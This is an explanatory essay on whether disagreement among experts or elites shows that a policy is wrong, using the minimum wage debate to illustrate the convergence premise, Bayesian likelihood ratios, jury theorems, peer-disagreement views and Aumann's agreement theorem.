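# Does expert or elite disagreement over a policy show that the policy is wrong?

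## What the inference claims and what it would need

An argument from disagreement moves from the fact that people hold opposing views on a question to a conclusion about the question itself. In public policy, the argument is usually that a measure must be a mistake because economists, officials or voters are divided over it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus observed that one person thinks good what another thinks bad, and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature. Philosophers have examined the moral version closely because some of them use it against moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. The policy version shares several of the faults they found.

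Written out, the policy version has three steps:

1. Informed people disagree about whether the policy is right.
2. If the policy were right, informed people would agree that it is.
3. Therefore the policy is wrong.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, as long as a policy that is not right counts as wrong. The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that informed people would agree about a right policy (the convergence premise).

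Without that premise, the conclusion does not follow. Enoch (2009), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism*, illustrates this with slavery. The ancient Greeks believed slavery was permissible, people now believe it is not, and some conclude that there is no objective truth about the matter. These beliefs show at most that people have not all accepted the same answer, and the Greeks may have been wrong. The conclusion would follow with the further premise that neither side is mistaken, but Enoch sees no reason to grant this unless one already rejects realism.

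The convergence premise has more support. The philosopher David Wiggins gave a version of it: "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence." Singh, writing about disagreement among moral philosophers, also finds it reasonable to expect experts to tend towards consensus in their field. But expecting people to tend to agree under favourable circumstances is much weaker than expecting them to agree now. For a policy, favourable circumstances would include conclusive evidence about its effects, people with the time and skill to weigh that evidence, no interests or loyalties that bias their judgement, and a shared view of what the policy is for. If any of these is missing, people can go on disputing a policy that is right.

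The minimum wage, the lowest hourly pay the law allows, shows how long such disagreement can last. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, Friedman (1966) observed that economists weed out false hypotheses slowly because they can seldom run controlled experiments. He still expected better evidence to narrow the dispute. *Was Friedman Wrong about Minimum Wage*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concedes that the dispute has not narrowed after more than seventy years and hundreds of studies. Its author, who opposes minimum wages, estimates that some 95 per cent of published studies find job losses. Others read the same literature differently, but if he is right, informed people can stay divided even where the evidence points heavily one way, and the convergence premise fails.

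### Who disagrees, and about what

"Informed people" covers groups whose divisions can mean different things. An expert has more relevant evidence or skill than most people on the question. An elite has unusual influence over policy, such as an official, an executive or a prominent commentator, and may or may not be an expert. A split among labour economists over the minimum wage may mean that the evidence is thin or hard to interpret. Politicians may split for the same reason, or because their parties and donors want different things. Members of the public may split because some would gain and others would lose, or because they trust different experts. As Buckmaster (2013) told readers at the Australian parliament in *When experts conflict*, non-experts are by definition badly placed to judge which of two experts is right. Expertise is also narrower than people suppose. Fileva, in *What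 Do Experts Know*, points out that a lockdown can leave people seriously depressed as well as slow a virus, so an epidemiologist who recommends one has only part of the relevant expertise. The convergence premise is most plausible when experts answer questions within their expertise.

It also matters whether they disagree about facts or values. An empirical mistake is a false belief about how things are or what a policy will cause. A contested value is an aim, or the weight given to it, on which informed people differ even when they agree about the facts. Friedman noted that two people may predict the same consequences from a law and still disagree about it because only one welcomes them. He thought that in economic policy this was less common than disagreement about the consequences themselves. In his view, both sides of the minimum-wage dispute wanted a living wage for all but disagreed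 about whether a legal minimum would reduce or increase poverty. Later surveys of economists have tested that judgement.

When two people hold contradictory factual beliefs, "there must be error somewhere", as the philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote. Baghramian, Carter and Cosker-Rowland quote the passage in *The Routledge Handbook of Philosophy of Disagreement* as a starting point for much of the modern debate. Disagreement alone does not show who is wrong, and it may be the critics. Over values it is less clear that anyone must be wrong. If one swimmer finds the lake pleasant and another does not, few would insist that one of them is mistaken. Philosophers dispute how far moral and political values resemble that case. To the extent that they do, more information need not lead people to agree, and the convergence premise does not apply.

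### Three strengths of conclusion

People who argue from disagreement may want any of three conclusions:

- The policy is wrong.
- The policy is more likely to be wrong than one would otherwise have thought.
- Nobody is entitled to be confident that the policy is right.

To conclude that the policy is wrong, the convergence premise, that informed people agree about right policies, must hold without exception. The claim that disagreement makes the policy more likely to be wrong requires only that informed people disagree more often about wrong policies than about right ones. The higher the ratio of those two rates, the more disagreement should raise the odds that the policy is wrong.

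The claim about confidence concerns the people who hold the beliefs and leaves open whether the policy is right. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes an argument by the philosopher Sarah McGrath that our controversial moral beliefs are not knowledge because controversial beliefs do not amount to knowledge. The reasoning is that if two experts regard each other as equally likely to be mistaken, neither has a reason to prefer their own belief. Lane (2025), in *Expert Disagreement and the Duty to Vote*, extends this to laypeople, arguing that they should suspend judgement when experts are deeply split. The experts' testimony then supports both sides, and their failure to agree suggests that the evidence is inconclusive or very complicated, so a layperson has little hope of settling the question alone. Lane counts a split of 53 to 47 as deep enough and one of 99 to 1 as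 clearly not, but he is unsure about 70 to 30.

Someone who suspends judgement about a policy cannot be confident that it is wrong or that it is right. A critic who argues that nobody can be sure the policy will work, and then claims that it will fail, is suspending judgement only about its success. Sampson also argues, in *The Self-Undermining Arguments from Disagreement*, that arguments from disagreement rest on premises that philosophers dispute, so by their own standard nobody should rely on them. The same objection seems to apply to the convergence premise.

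People who disagree about a policy can still agree in rejecting some of the alternatives. The entry *Inflation of Conflict* in Logically Fallacious, a popular catalogue of fallacies, gives the example of a child whose mother recommends two hours of study a night and whose father recommends half an hour. The child decides that neither parent knows what they are talking about and gives up studying, even though both parents think the child should study.

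### Ways a policy can be wrong

"Wrong" needs the same unpacking. Suppose a legislature raises the minimum wage in order to reduce poverty among low-paid workers.

A minimum wage rise meant to reduce poverty may fail if employers cut so many jobs that poverty grows. Whether that will happen is a matter of prediction, and disagreement among competent forecasters is a reason to be less confident in any forecast, whether of failure or success.

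Alternatively, the policy's aims may be bad or badly weighted. According to the Cato Institute article, Friedman also objected to minimum wages because they limit the freedom of workers and employers to agree the terms they choose. Someone who considers that freedom decisive would oppose a rise even if it cut poverty as promised. Such disagreement shows that a value is contested, but people have contested good aims as well as bad ones, and experts on labour markets have no special standing to settle the dispute.

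A policy can also succeed and still be wrong because there was a better option. Disagreement is especially weak evidence that a policy is wrong in this way. Ten economists might all think that a rise would help the poor, yet favour five different measures as the best way to help them. As they consider more measures, agreement on any one becomes harder to reach, even though one of them (or several, if they tie) must still be the best. Agreement among the ten that a particular alternative is better would count heavily against the rise.

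A policy can also be wrong in the sense that it was an unreasonable choice on the evidence available at the time, however it turned out. Lane draws on the political philosopher Jason Brennan's distinction between harmful voting, in which people support damaging policies without justification, and fortuitous voting, in which they support beneficial policies without sufficient justification. Brennan holds that even fortuitous voters impose an unjustified risk on their fellow citizens. Disagreement bears more directly on this kind of wrongness than on the other kinds, because a known split among experts is part of the evidence a decision-maker has. A government that treated one side's forecast as certain may have chosen badly even if the forecast came true. But if the evidence favoured neither side by much, a careful government could reasonably have chosen either option.

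Finally, a policy may lack legitimacy. On one view, the state may coerce people only on principles that all of them could reasonably accept. Disagreement can then be part of what makes a policy wrong, however well it works.

Enoch suspects that the moral argument from disagreement is popular partly because people confuse several different arguments. The same can easily happen with policy. For example, when a critic shows that ministers acted on a shaky forecast, listeners may conclude that the policy failed.

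### The symmetry objection

In 2016, Washington State voters decided whether to raise the state's minimum wage from $9.47 an hour to $13.50 by 2020. A 2015 poll had found economists divided over how a larger federal increase would affect employment. Lane uses the case to argue that voters could not have had justified beliefs about the measure's effects. It is an equally good test of the claim that disagreement makes a policy wrong.

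By the three steps, the rise was wrong because informed people disagreed about it, and they would have agreed if it had been right. But people who thought the rise was right thought leaving the wage alone was wrong, and their opponents thought the reverse, so informed people disagreed equally about both options. By the same reasoning, then, leaving the wage alone was also wrong, even though the ballot offered no other option and one of the two was going to happen.

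If "wrong" means worse than the alternative, this result is impossible, because two options cannot each be worse than the other. The disagreement was real, so the convergence premise must be false. Both options might still be wrong by some absolute standard, perhaps because either would leave many workers poor, but that would give a voter no reason to prefer one to the other.

The claim that disagreement makes error more likely is more defensible, but it cannot hold for both options at once. With two options and no tie, the probabilities that each is the worse choice must add up to 100 per cent, so disagreement cannot increase both. Suppose a voter is 90 per cent sure that the rise is right and drops to 60 on hearing how divided economists are. For this voter, the chance that the rise is wrong has gone from 10 to 40 per cent, while the chance that leaving the wage alone is wrong has fallen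 from 90 to 60. A voter who began on the other side would move the opposite way. Both voters end up closer to 50 per cent, and the disagreement does not favour either policy.

A person can suspend judgement about both options without contradiction, neither believing nor disbelieving that either is best, but must still either act or not act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Laksha is treating a patient and should probably suspend judgement on whether surgery or medication is best. If she keeps studying the case for days, she has in effect decided against surgery for those days.

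In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) found a similar defect in the strong form of that principle, under which regulators should act against possible harms without waiting for proof that they are likely. He argued that the principle, applied consistently, forbids inaction, strict regulation and everything in between, so it cannot guide a choice among them.

One way to break the symmetry is to put the burden of proof on change, so that a divided profession means leaving things as they are. The conclusion then rests on that presumption rather than on the disagreement, and the presumption needs its own defence. It also needs a definition of "as they are". Congress has not raised the federal minimum wage since 2009, for example, and keeping the figure fixed while prices rise slowly cuts what the wage will buy. Its purchasing power has fallen by 52 per cent since 1968, according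 to the Cato Institute article.

A third option can also remove the contradiction. Suppose that economists who are split over the minimum wage all agreed that a direct payment to poor households would do more good than either raising the wage or leaving it alone. Both choices about the wage would then be wrong, in the sense that a better option existed, and no contradiction would follow. The economists' agreement about the payment would establish this, and their disagreement over the wage would add nothing. If they were divided over the payment too, the strong inference would imply that all three options were wrong.

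## How much disagreement changes the odds that a policy is wrong

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far disagreement should raise the odds that a policy is wrong, given how often people disagree about wrong policies and about right ones. The calculation needs a definite meaning of "wrong", so here a minimum wage rise is wrong if it will increase poverty and right if it will reduce it.

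### Odds before and odds after

Let W stand for "the policy is wrong", R for "the policy is right" and D for the disagreement someone has observed. P(W | D) is the probability of W given D. Bayes' rule gives:

P(W | D) = P(W) × P(D | W) / P(D)

P(R | D) = P(R) × P(D | R) / P(D)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(D), the overall probability of seeing such disagreement, and leaves the odds form of the rule:

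P(W | D) / P(R | D) = [P(W) / P(R)] × [P(D | W) / P(D | R)]

The odds that a policy is wrong after an observation equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. The odds are the chance that the policy is wrong divided by the chance that it is right, so a 30 per cent chance of error means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the policy is wrong than if it is right. List (2004) points out in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* that this ratio does not depend on how probable anyone thought the hypothesis beforehand. A supporter and an opponent of a policy can therefore agree on how much a piece of evidence should change their odds, even if they end up with different odds.

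Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 per cent of policies are wrong, and that at least one expert dissents from 95 per cent of the wrong ones and 85 per cent of the right ones. Of 1,000 policies, 300 are wrong and 285 of those meet dissent, while 700 are right and 595 of those meet dissent. So 285 of the 880 disputed policies are wrong, or about 32 per cent. Dissent therefore raises the odds of error from 0.43 to 0.48, a factor of about 1.12, which is the likelihood ratio (95/85).

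The share of right policies that experts dissent from, 85 per cent, matters as much as the 95 per cent for wrong policies, though people who argue from disagreement tend to dwell on the latter. If experts dissented from only 10 per cent of right policies, the ratio would be 9.5, and disagreement would raise the chance that a policy is wrong from 30 per cent to about 80. Disagreement would prove a policy wrong only if experts never dissented from right ones, which is the convergence premise again.

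With the original figures, complete agreement would be more informative than dissent. Wrong policies go unopposed a third as often as right ones (5 per cent against 15 per cent), so complete agreement lowers the chance of error from 30 per cent to 12.5 per cent.

In a large profession, right and wrong policies are likely to draw at least one dissenter at similar rates. If each of 100 economists, judging separately, has a 2 per cent chance of objecting to a right policy and a 3 per cent chance of objecting to a wrong one, at least one of them will object to about 87 per cent of right policies and 95 per cent of wrong ones. With 1,000 economists, both figures are practically 100 per cent, so a journalist who phones them until one objects learns almost nothing about whether the policy is wrong.

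### Counting both sides

Solomon observes in *Scientific consensus needs dissent* that people often treat expert disagreement as a sign of what is uncertain. That is reasonable as a rough habit, but "experts disagree" leaves out most of the information, which is how many experts are on each side.

The French philosopher and mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem in 1785. It concerns a group that votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the members judge independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100 per cent as the group grows. When each member is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75 per cent of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98 per cent.

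These figures give the chance, before anyone has voted, that a group will reach the right answer. An observer of a divided profession already knows the vote and wants to know which side is right. List uses Bayes' rule to work this out. Suppose there are 100 independent economists, each right 60 per cent of the time. Each has a 60 per cent chance of calling the policy wrong if it is wrong, and a 40 per cent chance if it is right. Each economist who calls it wrong therefore multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 60/40, or 1.5, and each who calls it right divides them by 1.5. If 60 call it wrong and 40 call it right, 40 on each side cancel out, and the remaining 20 critics multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power 20, or about 3,300.

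| Economists calling the policy wrong and right | Likelihood ratio | A 30 per cent chance of error becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 and 40 | about 3,300 | over 99.9 per cent |
| 55 and 45 | about 58 | 96 per cent |
| 51 and 49 | 2.25 | 49 per cent |
| 50 and 50 | 1 | 30 per cent |
| 45 and 55 | about 0.017 | 0.7 per cent |
| 40 and 60 | about 0.0003 | 0.01 per cent |

A newspaper could truthfully report any of these splits as "economists are divided". In this model, an even split would happen only about once in a hundred votes, but it would be equally unlikely whether the policy was right or wrong, so it doesn't change the odds. Learning only that at least one of the 100 calls the policy wrong barely changes them either, because that was almost certain to happen in both cases.

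In Condorcet's model, the strength of the evidence from a vote depends only on the difference between the number of votes on each side. Christian List compares a jury that votes 12 to 0 for guilt with one that votes 507 to 493. The nearly even vote is stronger evidence of guilt because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12, though most people would trust the unanimous jury more. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, the unanimous vote multiplies the odds of guilt by about 130, and the nearly even vote multiplies them by about 290.

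This makes it hard to say what percentage counts as a deep split. Lane thought that a split of 53 to 47 was deep enough for laypeople to suspend judgement. If 53 of 100 independent economists call the policy wrong, the margin is 6, the ratio is about 11, and the chance that the policy is wrong rises from 30 to 83 per cent. If 530 of 1,000 call it wrong, the percentage is the same, but the margin is 60 and the ratio is in the tens of billions.

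A 53 per cent majority of a profession does not justify that much certainty. If 1,000 independent economists were each right 60 per cent of the time, about 600 would be right, and a vote as close as 530 to 470 would almost never happen. Such a close vote suggests that the economists are less reliable than the model assumes, or that they are not judging independently.

### When the assumptions fail

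Assuming that experts judge independently inflates the numbers more than any other assumption. Suppose the same 100 economists form five blocs of 20. The members of each bloc use the same data and methods and always reach the same answer, and each bloc is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The headcount can still be 60 to 40 against the policy, but there are now only five independent judgements, split three to two. The margin is 1, the ratio is 1.5, and a 30 per cent chance of error rises to about 39 per cent, the same as after hearing from one economist who opposes the policy.

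People's judgments can be correlated even if they don't influence one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even secret ballots are rarely statistically independent, because voters share evidence, concepts and methods. If one voter is right, the shared evidence is more likely to have been good, so the others are more likely to be right too. Shared evidence that misleads one voter will probably mislead many.

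Independence is more plausible if we hold the shared evidence fixed and consider only people's remaining errors. But this undermines the assumption about competence, because when the shared evidence is misleading, people who rely on it will be wrong more often than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem that allows for this. In that version, larger groups still do better, but their reliability levels off at the probability that the shared evidence points the right way (plus half the probability that it points neither way).

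A 60 to 40 split is much weaker evidence against a policy when the economists rely on the same evidence. Suppose that the shared evidence is good in three disputes out of four, and that each economist is then right 60 per cent of the time. In the fourth, it is misleading and each is right only 40 per cent of the time. If 60 of 100 economists call the policy wrong, then almost certainly either it is wrong and the evidence was good, or it is right and the evidence was misleading. Good evidence is three times as likely as misleading evidence, so the ratio is about 3, where it had been 3,300. The 30 per cent chance of error rises to 56 per cent, and polling another 10,000 economists who rely on the same evidence could not raise it further.

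Even when people judge independently, what their vote shows depends on how often they are right. If each of the 100 economists is right only 51 per cent of the time, a 60 to 40 vote against the policy gives a ratio of about 2.2. If each is right 50 per cent of the time, the ratio is 1, and at 40 per cent the same vote would be strong evidence that the policy was right. Condorcet also assumed that everyone is equally reliable. When they are not, each opinion has its own ratio. One expert who is right 90 per cent of the time has a ratio of 9, which slightly outweighs the combined ratio of 7.6 from five experts on the other side who are each right 60 per cent of the time. Adding less reliable people to a group can therefore make its majority less likely to be right.

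A less obvious assumption is that experts are as good at recognising right policies as wrong ones. List shows that without it, the strength of the evidence no longer depends on the margin alone. Suppose economists call 80 per cent of wrong policies wrong but also call 40 per cent of right ones wrong, perhaps because they find fault easily. They are still right more often than not about both kinds of policy. Of 100 economists, about 80 would criticise a wrong policy and about 40 a right one. If 60 do, the likelihood ratio is about 0.09, and a 30 per cent chance that the policy is wrong falls to about 4 per cent. The clear majority against the policy is evidence in its favour, because a wrong policy would probably have drawn more critics. If all 20 members of a smaller panel criticised the policy, the margin would also be 20, but the odds that the policy is wrong would be multiplied by about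 a million.

So a count of critics means little without some idea of how many of the same people would criticise a good policy. It also means little if it leaves out those who don't share the criticism. An open letter with 60 signatures doesn't show how many people disagree with the signatories, and if its organisers could have found 60 signatories against almost any policy, the letter is hardly evidence that this one is wrong.

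Finally, the question must have a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. "Will this rise reduce poverty?" has such an answer, but "Is a reduction in poverty worth the loss of freedom to agree any wage?" may not. If it doesn't, nobody has a 60 per cent chance of getting it right, and the calculation does not apply. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the problem in politics is often an ambiguous question. In a presidential election, some voters may be judging who would best promote the public good, and others who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. Similarly, if some economists oppose the rise because they expect it to increase poverty and others because they would prefer a tax credit, counting them together does not give the margin on either question.

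### Agreement among people who often disagree

When experts are divided over part of a subject, outsiders often trust them less on the rest of it. Some climate sceptics have argued that because climate scientists disagree about whether global warming recently paused, the public should not trust them when they agree that human activity has warmed the planet. Scientists seem to fear this reaction. According to a study by John Beatty, the geneticists who wrote a 1956 report on atomic radiation for the US National Academy of Sciences presented a consensus on how much mutation different doses would probably cause, but withheld how much they disagreed about how uncertain the estimates were and how to calculate them.

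Dellsén argues in *When Expert Disagreement Supports the Consensus* that disagreement among experts on some questions gives outsiders a reason to trust them on related questions where they agree.

His Bayesian version of the argument concerns an outsider who cannot assess the evidence directly. The outsider knows that experts have reached a consensus on some theory (call this *con*) and wants to know whether the evidence available to them really justifies it (*jus*). The outsider then learns that the same experts disagree about other theories in their field (*dis*). In the odds form, the odds of *jus* are multiplied by:

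P(*dis* | *con* and *jus*) / P(*dis* | *con* and not *jus*)

The disagreement therefore supports the consensus if this ratio is greater than 1, which is true when experts who agree on a justified theory are more likely to disagree about other things than experts who agree on an unjustified one.

Dellsén thinks it does hold. Experts who all accept a theory that their evidence does not justify probably agree too easily, so they would tend to agree about other theories as well. Experts who still disagree about much of their field have shown that they do not agree so easily. He adds, following John Stuart Mill, that a group used to disagreement is more critical and so less likely to accept an unjustified theory.

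Suppose an outsider thinks a consensus among economists is 80 per cent likely to be justified. Suppose also that 90 per cent of fields with a justified consensus are divided over related questions, compared with 60 per cent of fields with an unjustified one. Such division is then 1.5 times as common when the consensus is justified, so learning that the economists are divided over related questions should raise the outsider's estimate to about 86 per cent.

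Experts might agree because each has examined the evidence critically, or because they follow their colleagues or some authority. Either would explain a consensus equally well. But when economists agree on one question and disagree on neighbouring ones, the disagreement is easier to explain if they follow the evidence, which may be less clear on those questions, than if they simply follow one another.

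Dellsén argues that disagreement does not show that experts are irrational. The objection he is answering is that rational people with the same evidence would reach the same conclusion, but experts often have different evidence or background beliefs, and even rational people sometimes make mistakes. If none of this explains a dispute, the dispute would still show only that some of the experts are irrational. The consensus also includes the rational experts, who would probably not have joined it without good evidence.

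The argument's strength depends on the likelihood ratio, which Dellsén bases on plausibility rather than data. He accepts that someone could reject his assumption about the two rates without contradicting themselves. The assumption seems weakest in a field where evidence of every kind is thin. Experts there may disagree about most things because they have little evidence, and may agree about the rest for equally poor reasons, in which case the ratio could be below 1. Dellsén also limits the argument to factual questions within one field, so physicists' disagreement about the existence of God gives no reason to trust physics. The argument concludes only that the experts' evidence justifies their view, which could still be false.

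Within those limits, the argument can support either side of a policy dispute. If economists disagree about how many jobs a minimum wage rise would eliminate but agree that it would reduce poverty, their disagreement is a modest reason to trust them about poverty. If they agree that it would increase poverty but disagree about what to do instead, their disagreement strengthens the case against the rise.

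### When unanimity lowers confidence

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that unanimity can be weaker evidence than a few matching opinions when everyone may share the same fault. Unanimous support is therefore not always the best evidence for a policy, although one would expect it to be if disagreement counted against the policy.

One of their examples is an identity parade, in which witnesses try to pick out a criminal from a line of six people. They assume that the suspect is as likely to be guilty as innocent. Based on an experiment with a simulated crime, they put the chance that a witness picks the suspect at 52 per cent if the suspect is guilty and about 13 per cent if not. Each identification in a fair parade therefore multiplies the odds of guilt by about 4. They also suppose that 1 parade in 100 is biased, perhaps because the suspect is the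 only person in the line who fits the description. In a biased parade, each witness has a 90 per cent chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

| Witnesses, all of whom pick the suspect | Chance of guilt if every parade is fair | Chance of guilt if 1 parade in 100 is biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 per cent | 79 per cent |
| 3 | 98 per cent | 94 per cent |
| 5 | 99.9 per cent | 88 per cent |
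| 10 | over 99.99 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 13 | over 99.99 per cent | 52 per cent |

The probability of guilt falls because real witnesses make mistakes. Even when the suspect is guilty, 13 witnesses at a fair parade will almost never all pick the same person, but at a biased parade they will about a quarter of the time. Three matching identifications raise the chance that the parade was biased from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, and thirteen raise it to 96 per cent. By then the identifications have almost no bearing on guilt, so the probability of guilt is nearly back where it started. Even if only 1 parade in 10,000 is biased, ten matching witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

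Gunn and colleagues find the same idea in ancient Jewish law. A court of 23 judges could condemn a defendant to death by a majority of at least two, but if all 23 voted to condemn, the defendant went free.

In the identity parade model, the chance of guilt stays above the original 50 per cent however many witnesses agree, so unanimity never becomes evidence of innocence. The result also depends on a fault that makes the witnesses completely useless. In the same paper's example of laboratory tests on a Roman pot, if faulty tests still gave slightly different results for different origins, confidence would fall and then rise again as the tests accumulated. Economists who all rely on one forecasting model may be more like those tests, because even a poor model may be somewhat more likely to predict failure for policies that will fail. Their unanimity would then still be some evidence that a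 policy will fail, though far weaker evidence than the number of economists suggests.

In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén applies similar reasoning to scientists who may copy one another. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist René Blondlot announced that he had discovered "N-rays", a form of radiation that does not exist. Several other French physicists then claimed to have observed them, presumably because of his standing.

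Dellsén uses an imagined group of 100 experts, at least 51 of whom accept a theory, to show how a few dissenters could make it more credible. There is a 1 per cent chance of groupthink, in which virtually all the others adopt the majority's view. Otherwise each of the others judges independently, with a 90 per cent chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10 per cent chance if it is false. If the theory is true and the other 49 judge independently, the chance that all of them accept it is only about 0.6 per cent, while the chance that exactly five dissent is about 18 per cent. Groupthink, by contrast, tends to produce near-total agreement. In this example the evidence for the theory is strongest when 95 of the 100 accept it, and acceptance by all 100 supports it only about as much as acceptance by 86.

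The exact figures depend on the probabilities he chose, and he does not claim that some dissent is always better than none. For example, scientists have so much evidence that the Earth is roughly spherical that their unanimity is not suspicious. Predictions about a new policy seldom have that much evidence behind them. Someone who refuses to support a new policy until every economist does may be waiting for weaker evidence than a 95 to 5 split would provide.

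## What to believe when equally informed people disagree

The calculations so far are for an outsider who knows how experts are divided but has not studied the evidence. An economist who has studied it and believes that a minimum wage rise will reduce poverty is in a different position when she learns that a colleague disagrees. If he has read the same studies, she learns nothing new about wages or jobs from his opinion, but it is some evidence that she has misread the studies.

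Philosophers call two people epistemic peers on a question if they are about equally well informed and reliable. Philosophers dispute how far a person should change her mind when a peer disagrees with her.

### Splitting the difference

According to the equal weight view, a person should give a peer's opinion the same weight as her own. The philosopher Adam Elga defends this view, and David Christensen is sympathetic to it. Suppose two friends who are equally good at arithmetic split a restaurant bill evenly, and one calculates that each owes $28 while the other gets $31. Neither has a reason to trust her own answer more just because it is hers, so until they check, each should think the other equally likely to be right. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly compares such people to the owners of two equally reliable thermometers, one reading 68 degrees and the other 72.

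If the economist is 80 per cent confident that the rise will reduce poverty and her colleague is 20 per cent confident, the equal weight view requires both to move to 50 per cent.

Elga mainly argues that people who favour their own judgement end up with an absurdly high opinion of themselves. Suppose one of the two economists is 70 per cent confident that she is right whenever they disagree about a forecast. After 100 disagreements, she will think she was right in about 70 of them and conclude that she is the better forecaster, even though nobody has checked any of the forecasts. Her colleague could reach the opposite conclusion in the same way.

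Some answers seem too absurd to deserve equal weight. In an example of Christensen's, two friends work out each person's share of the bill for a modest dinner, and one gets $28 while the other gets $280. Elga thinks the equal weight view can allow for this. On that view, the first friend's confidence should match how likely she would have thought she was to be right, before doing the sum, if they disagreed and the other answer seemed absurd to her. Most people would expect to be right in that case. But if her friend finds $28 just as absurd, and each of them has been right in about half of such disputes, the two answers deserve equal weight again. Opponents in a policy dispute often find each other's views absurd, so the apparent absurdity of the other side's view is seldom a good reason for either side to stay confident.

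### Why the original evidence still counts

Kelly objects that on the equal weight view it makes no difference what the evidence supports. Suppose the studies do make it 80 per cent likely that the rise will reduce poverty, so the economist has read them correctly and her colleague has badly misread them. On that view, both should still move 30 points. Kelly accepts that both should move, but finds it implausible that they should move equally far.

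He also argues that the equal weight view makes reasonable belief too easy. Two people might have evidence that makes a hypothesis 30 per cent likely, but misjudge it, so that one is 70 per cent confident and the other 90. They then meet and settle on 80. On the equal weight view, 80 per cent is now the reasonable level of confidence for both, even though neither was reasonable beforehand and neither has any good evidence to offer the other.

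On Kelly's alternative, the total evidence view, what the economists should believe once they have compared notes depends on both the studies and their two opposite reactions to them. The reactions are about equally strong, but they do not simply cancel out, because together they add to the evidence for suspending judgement. If the studies alone support 80 per cent, the reasonable level falls to between 50 and 80 for both economists. The supporter should become less sure, and the critic, who should never have been at 20, should change sides.

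Peers' opinions count as evidence even when the peers are mistaken. Kelly imagines a mathematician who finds a correct proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to her colleagues separately, and every one of them says it is unsound. It would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain that the proof is correct. If all the rejections together should lower her confidence, the first should have lowered it a little. As more peers judge the evidence independently, their opinions count for more and the original evidence for less. With enough independent peers, the total evidence view gives practically the same answers as the equal weight view.

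The total evidence view is harder to apply, because the critic also believes he has read the studies correctly. If both economists trust their own reading and move less than halfway toward the other's view, only one of them is right to do so, and neither can tell which. Kelly grants that people cannot always tell whether they have responded well to evidence, which is why he thinks a peer's disagreement matters.

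### Standing firm

On the steadfast view, a person may sometimes keep her confidence after learning that a peer disagrees. The view is most plausible when the evidence permits more than one reasonable response. Kelly describes two people with the same evidence, one 70 per cent confident of something and the other slightly less. Each already accepted that the other's level would be reasonable, so it is hard to see why either must change on learning that someone holds it. He thinks a defender of the equal weight view must reply that any body of evidence supports exactly one level of confidence (the uniqueness thesis). The thesis implies that someone at 70 per cent is unreasonable if the correct figure is 69, and Kelly doubts that.

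The difference in that example is small. When one economist is 80 per cent confident that the rise will help and the other is 20 per cent confident, defending both requires claiming that the same studies make it reasonable to expect either success or failure. That claim is more plausible when there are few good studies and economists have to rely on different assumptions about how employers behave.

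Standing firm also has a drawback. Elgin points out in *Persistent disagreement* that people who can easily dismiss a peer's opinion seem to lose a way of correcting their own mistakes, since the disagreement gives them no reason to re-examine their position or look for more evidence.

The equal weight view seems to require its own supporters to become less confident of it, because philosophers disagree about it. Sampson made a similar point about arguments from disagreement in general. Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, accepts that this problem refutes any view on which people should always move toward the opinion of a trusted adviser who disagrees. He thinks a more limited view survives, on which people should do so on many matters but not on how to respond to disagreement.

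### Aumann's agreement theorem

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people cannot knowingly disagree about a matter of fact, even if they have different evidence. Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, set out the conditions:

- Both people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- They have common priors, meaning that they would assign the same probabilities if they had the same information.
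- Their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows, and so on without end.

If all three hold, the two estimates must be equal.

Suppose both economists start out thinking the rise equally likely to reduce or increase poverty. She then reads a study that raises the probability she gives to a reduction to 80 per cent, and he reads an independent one that lowers his to 40. They tell each other only these estimates. Because each knows where the other started, she can work out that his study multiplies the odds of a reduction by 2/3, and he can work out that hers multiplies them by 4. Combining the two, both arrive at odds of 8 to 3, or about 73 per cent.

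The general proof is short. Let A be the event that the rise reduces poverty, and suppose it is common knowledge that her estimate of A is *p* and his is *q*. Let C be the set of all possible situations compatible with what is common knowledge between them. Her information may differ from one situation in C to another, but it always leads her to *p*. The probability of A given C is a weighted average of her estimates across those situations, all of which are *p*, so:

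P(A | C) = *p*

The same reasoning applied to him gives:

P(A | C) = *q*

Because they have the same prior, P(A | C) is the same number in both lines, so *p* = *q*.

Few people meet these conditions exactly, but later theorists have relaxed several of them. For example, Cowen and Hanson report that if two people are only nearly certain of each other's estimates, the estimates can differ only slightly. The result also holds for people with many biases, as long as some part of their mind seeks the truth and corrects for them. But theorists cannot drop the assumption of common priors, because two people with different priors can share all their evidence, reason perfectly and still disagree.

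### Whether lasting disagreement is honest

Real people often keep disagreeing about facts after long discussion. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson conclude that most such disagreement is dishonest. They mean that people break standards of reasoning that they expect others to follow, not that people lie about their opinions.

Cowen and Hanson think the most likely explanation for lasting disagreement is that most people start out believing, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey they cite, 94 per cent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. In another, almost half of the sociologists expected to become one of the top ten leaders in their field. Yet people readily criticise this kind of self-flattery in others. Cowen and Hanson infer that people deceive themselves when they judge themselves,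 and that they want things besides truth from their beliefs, such as self-confidence or a reputation for original thinking.

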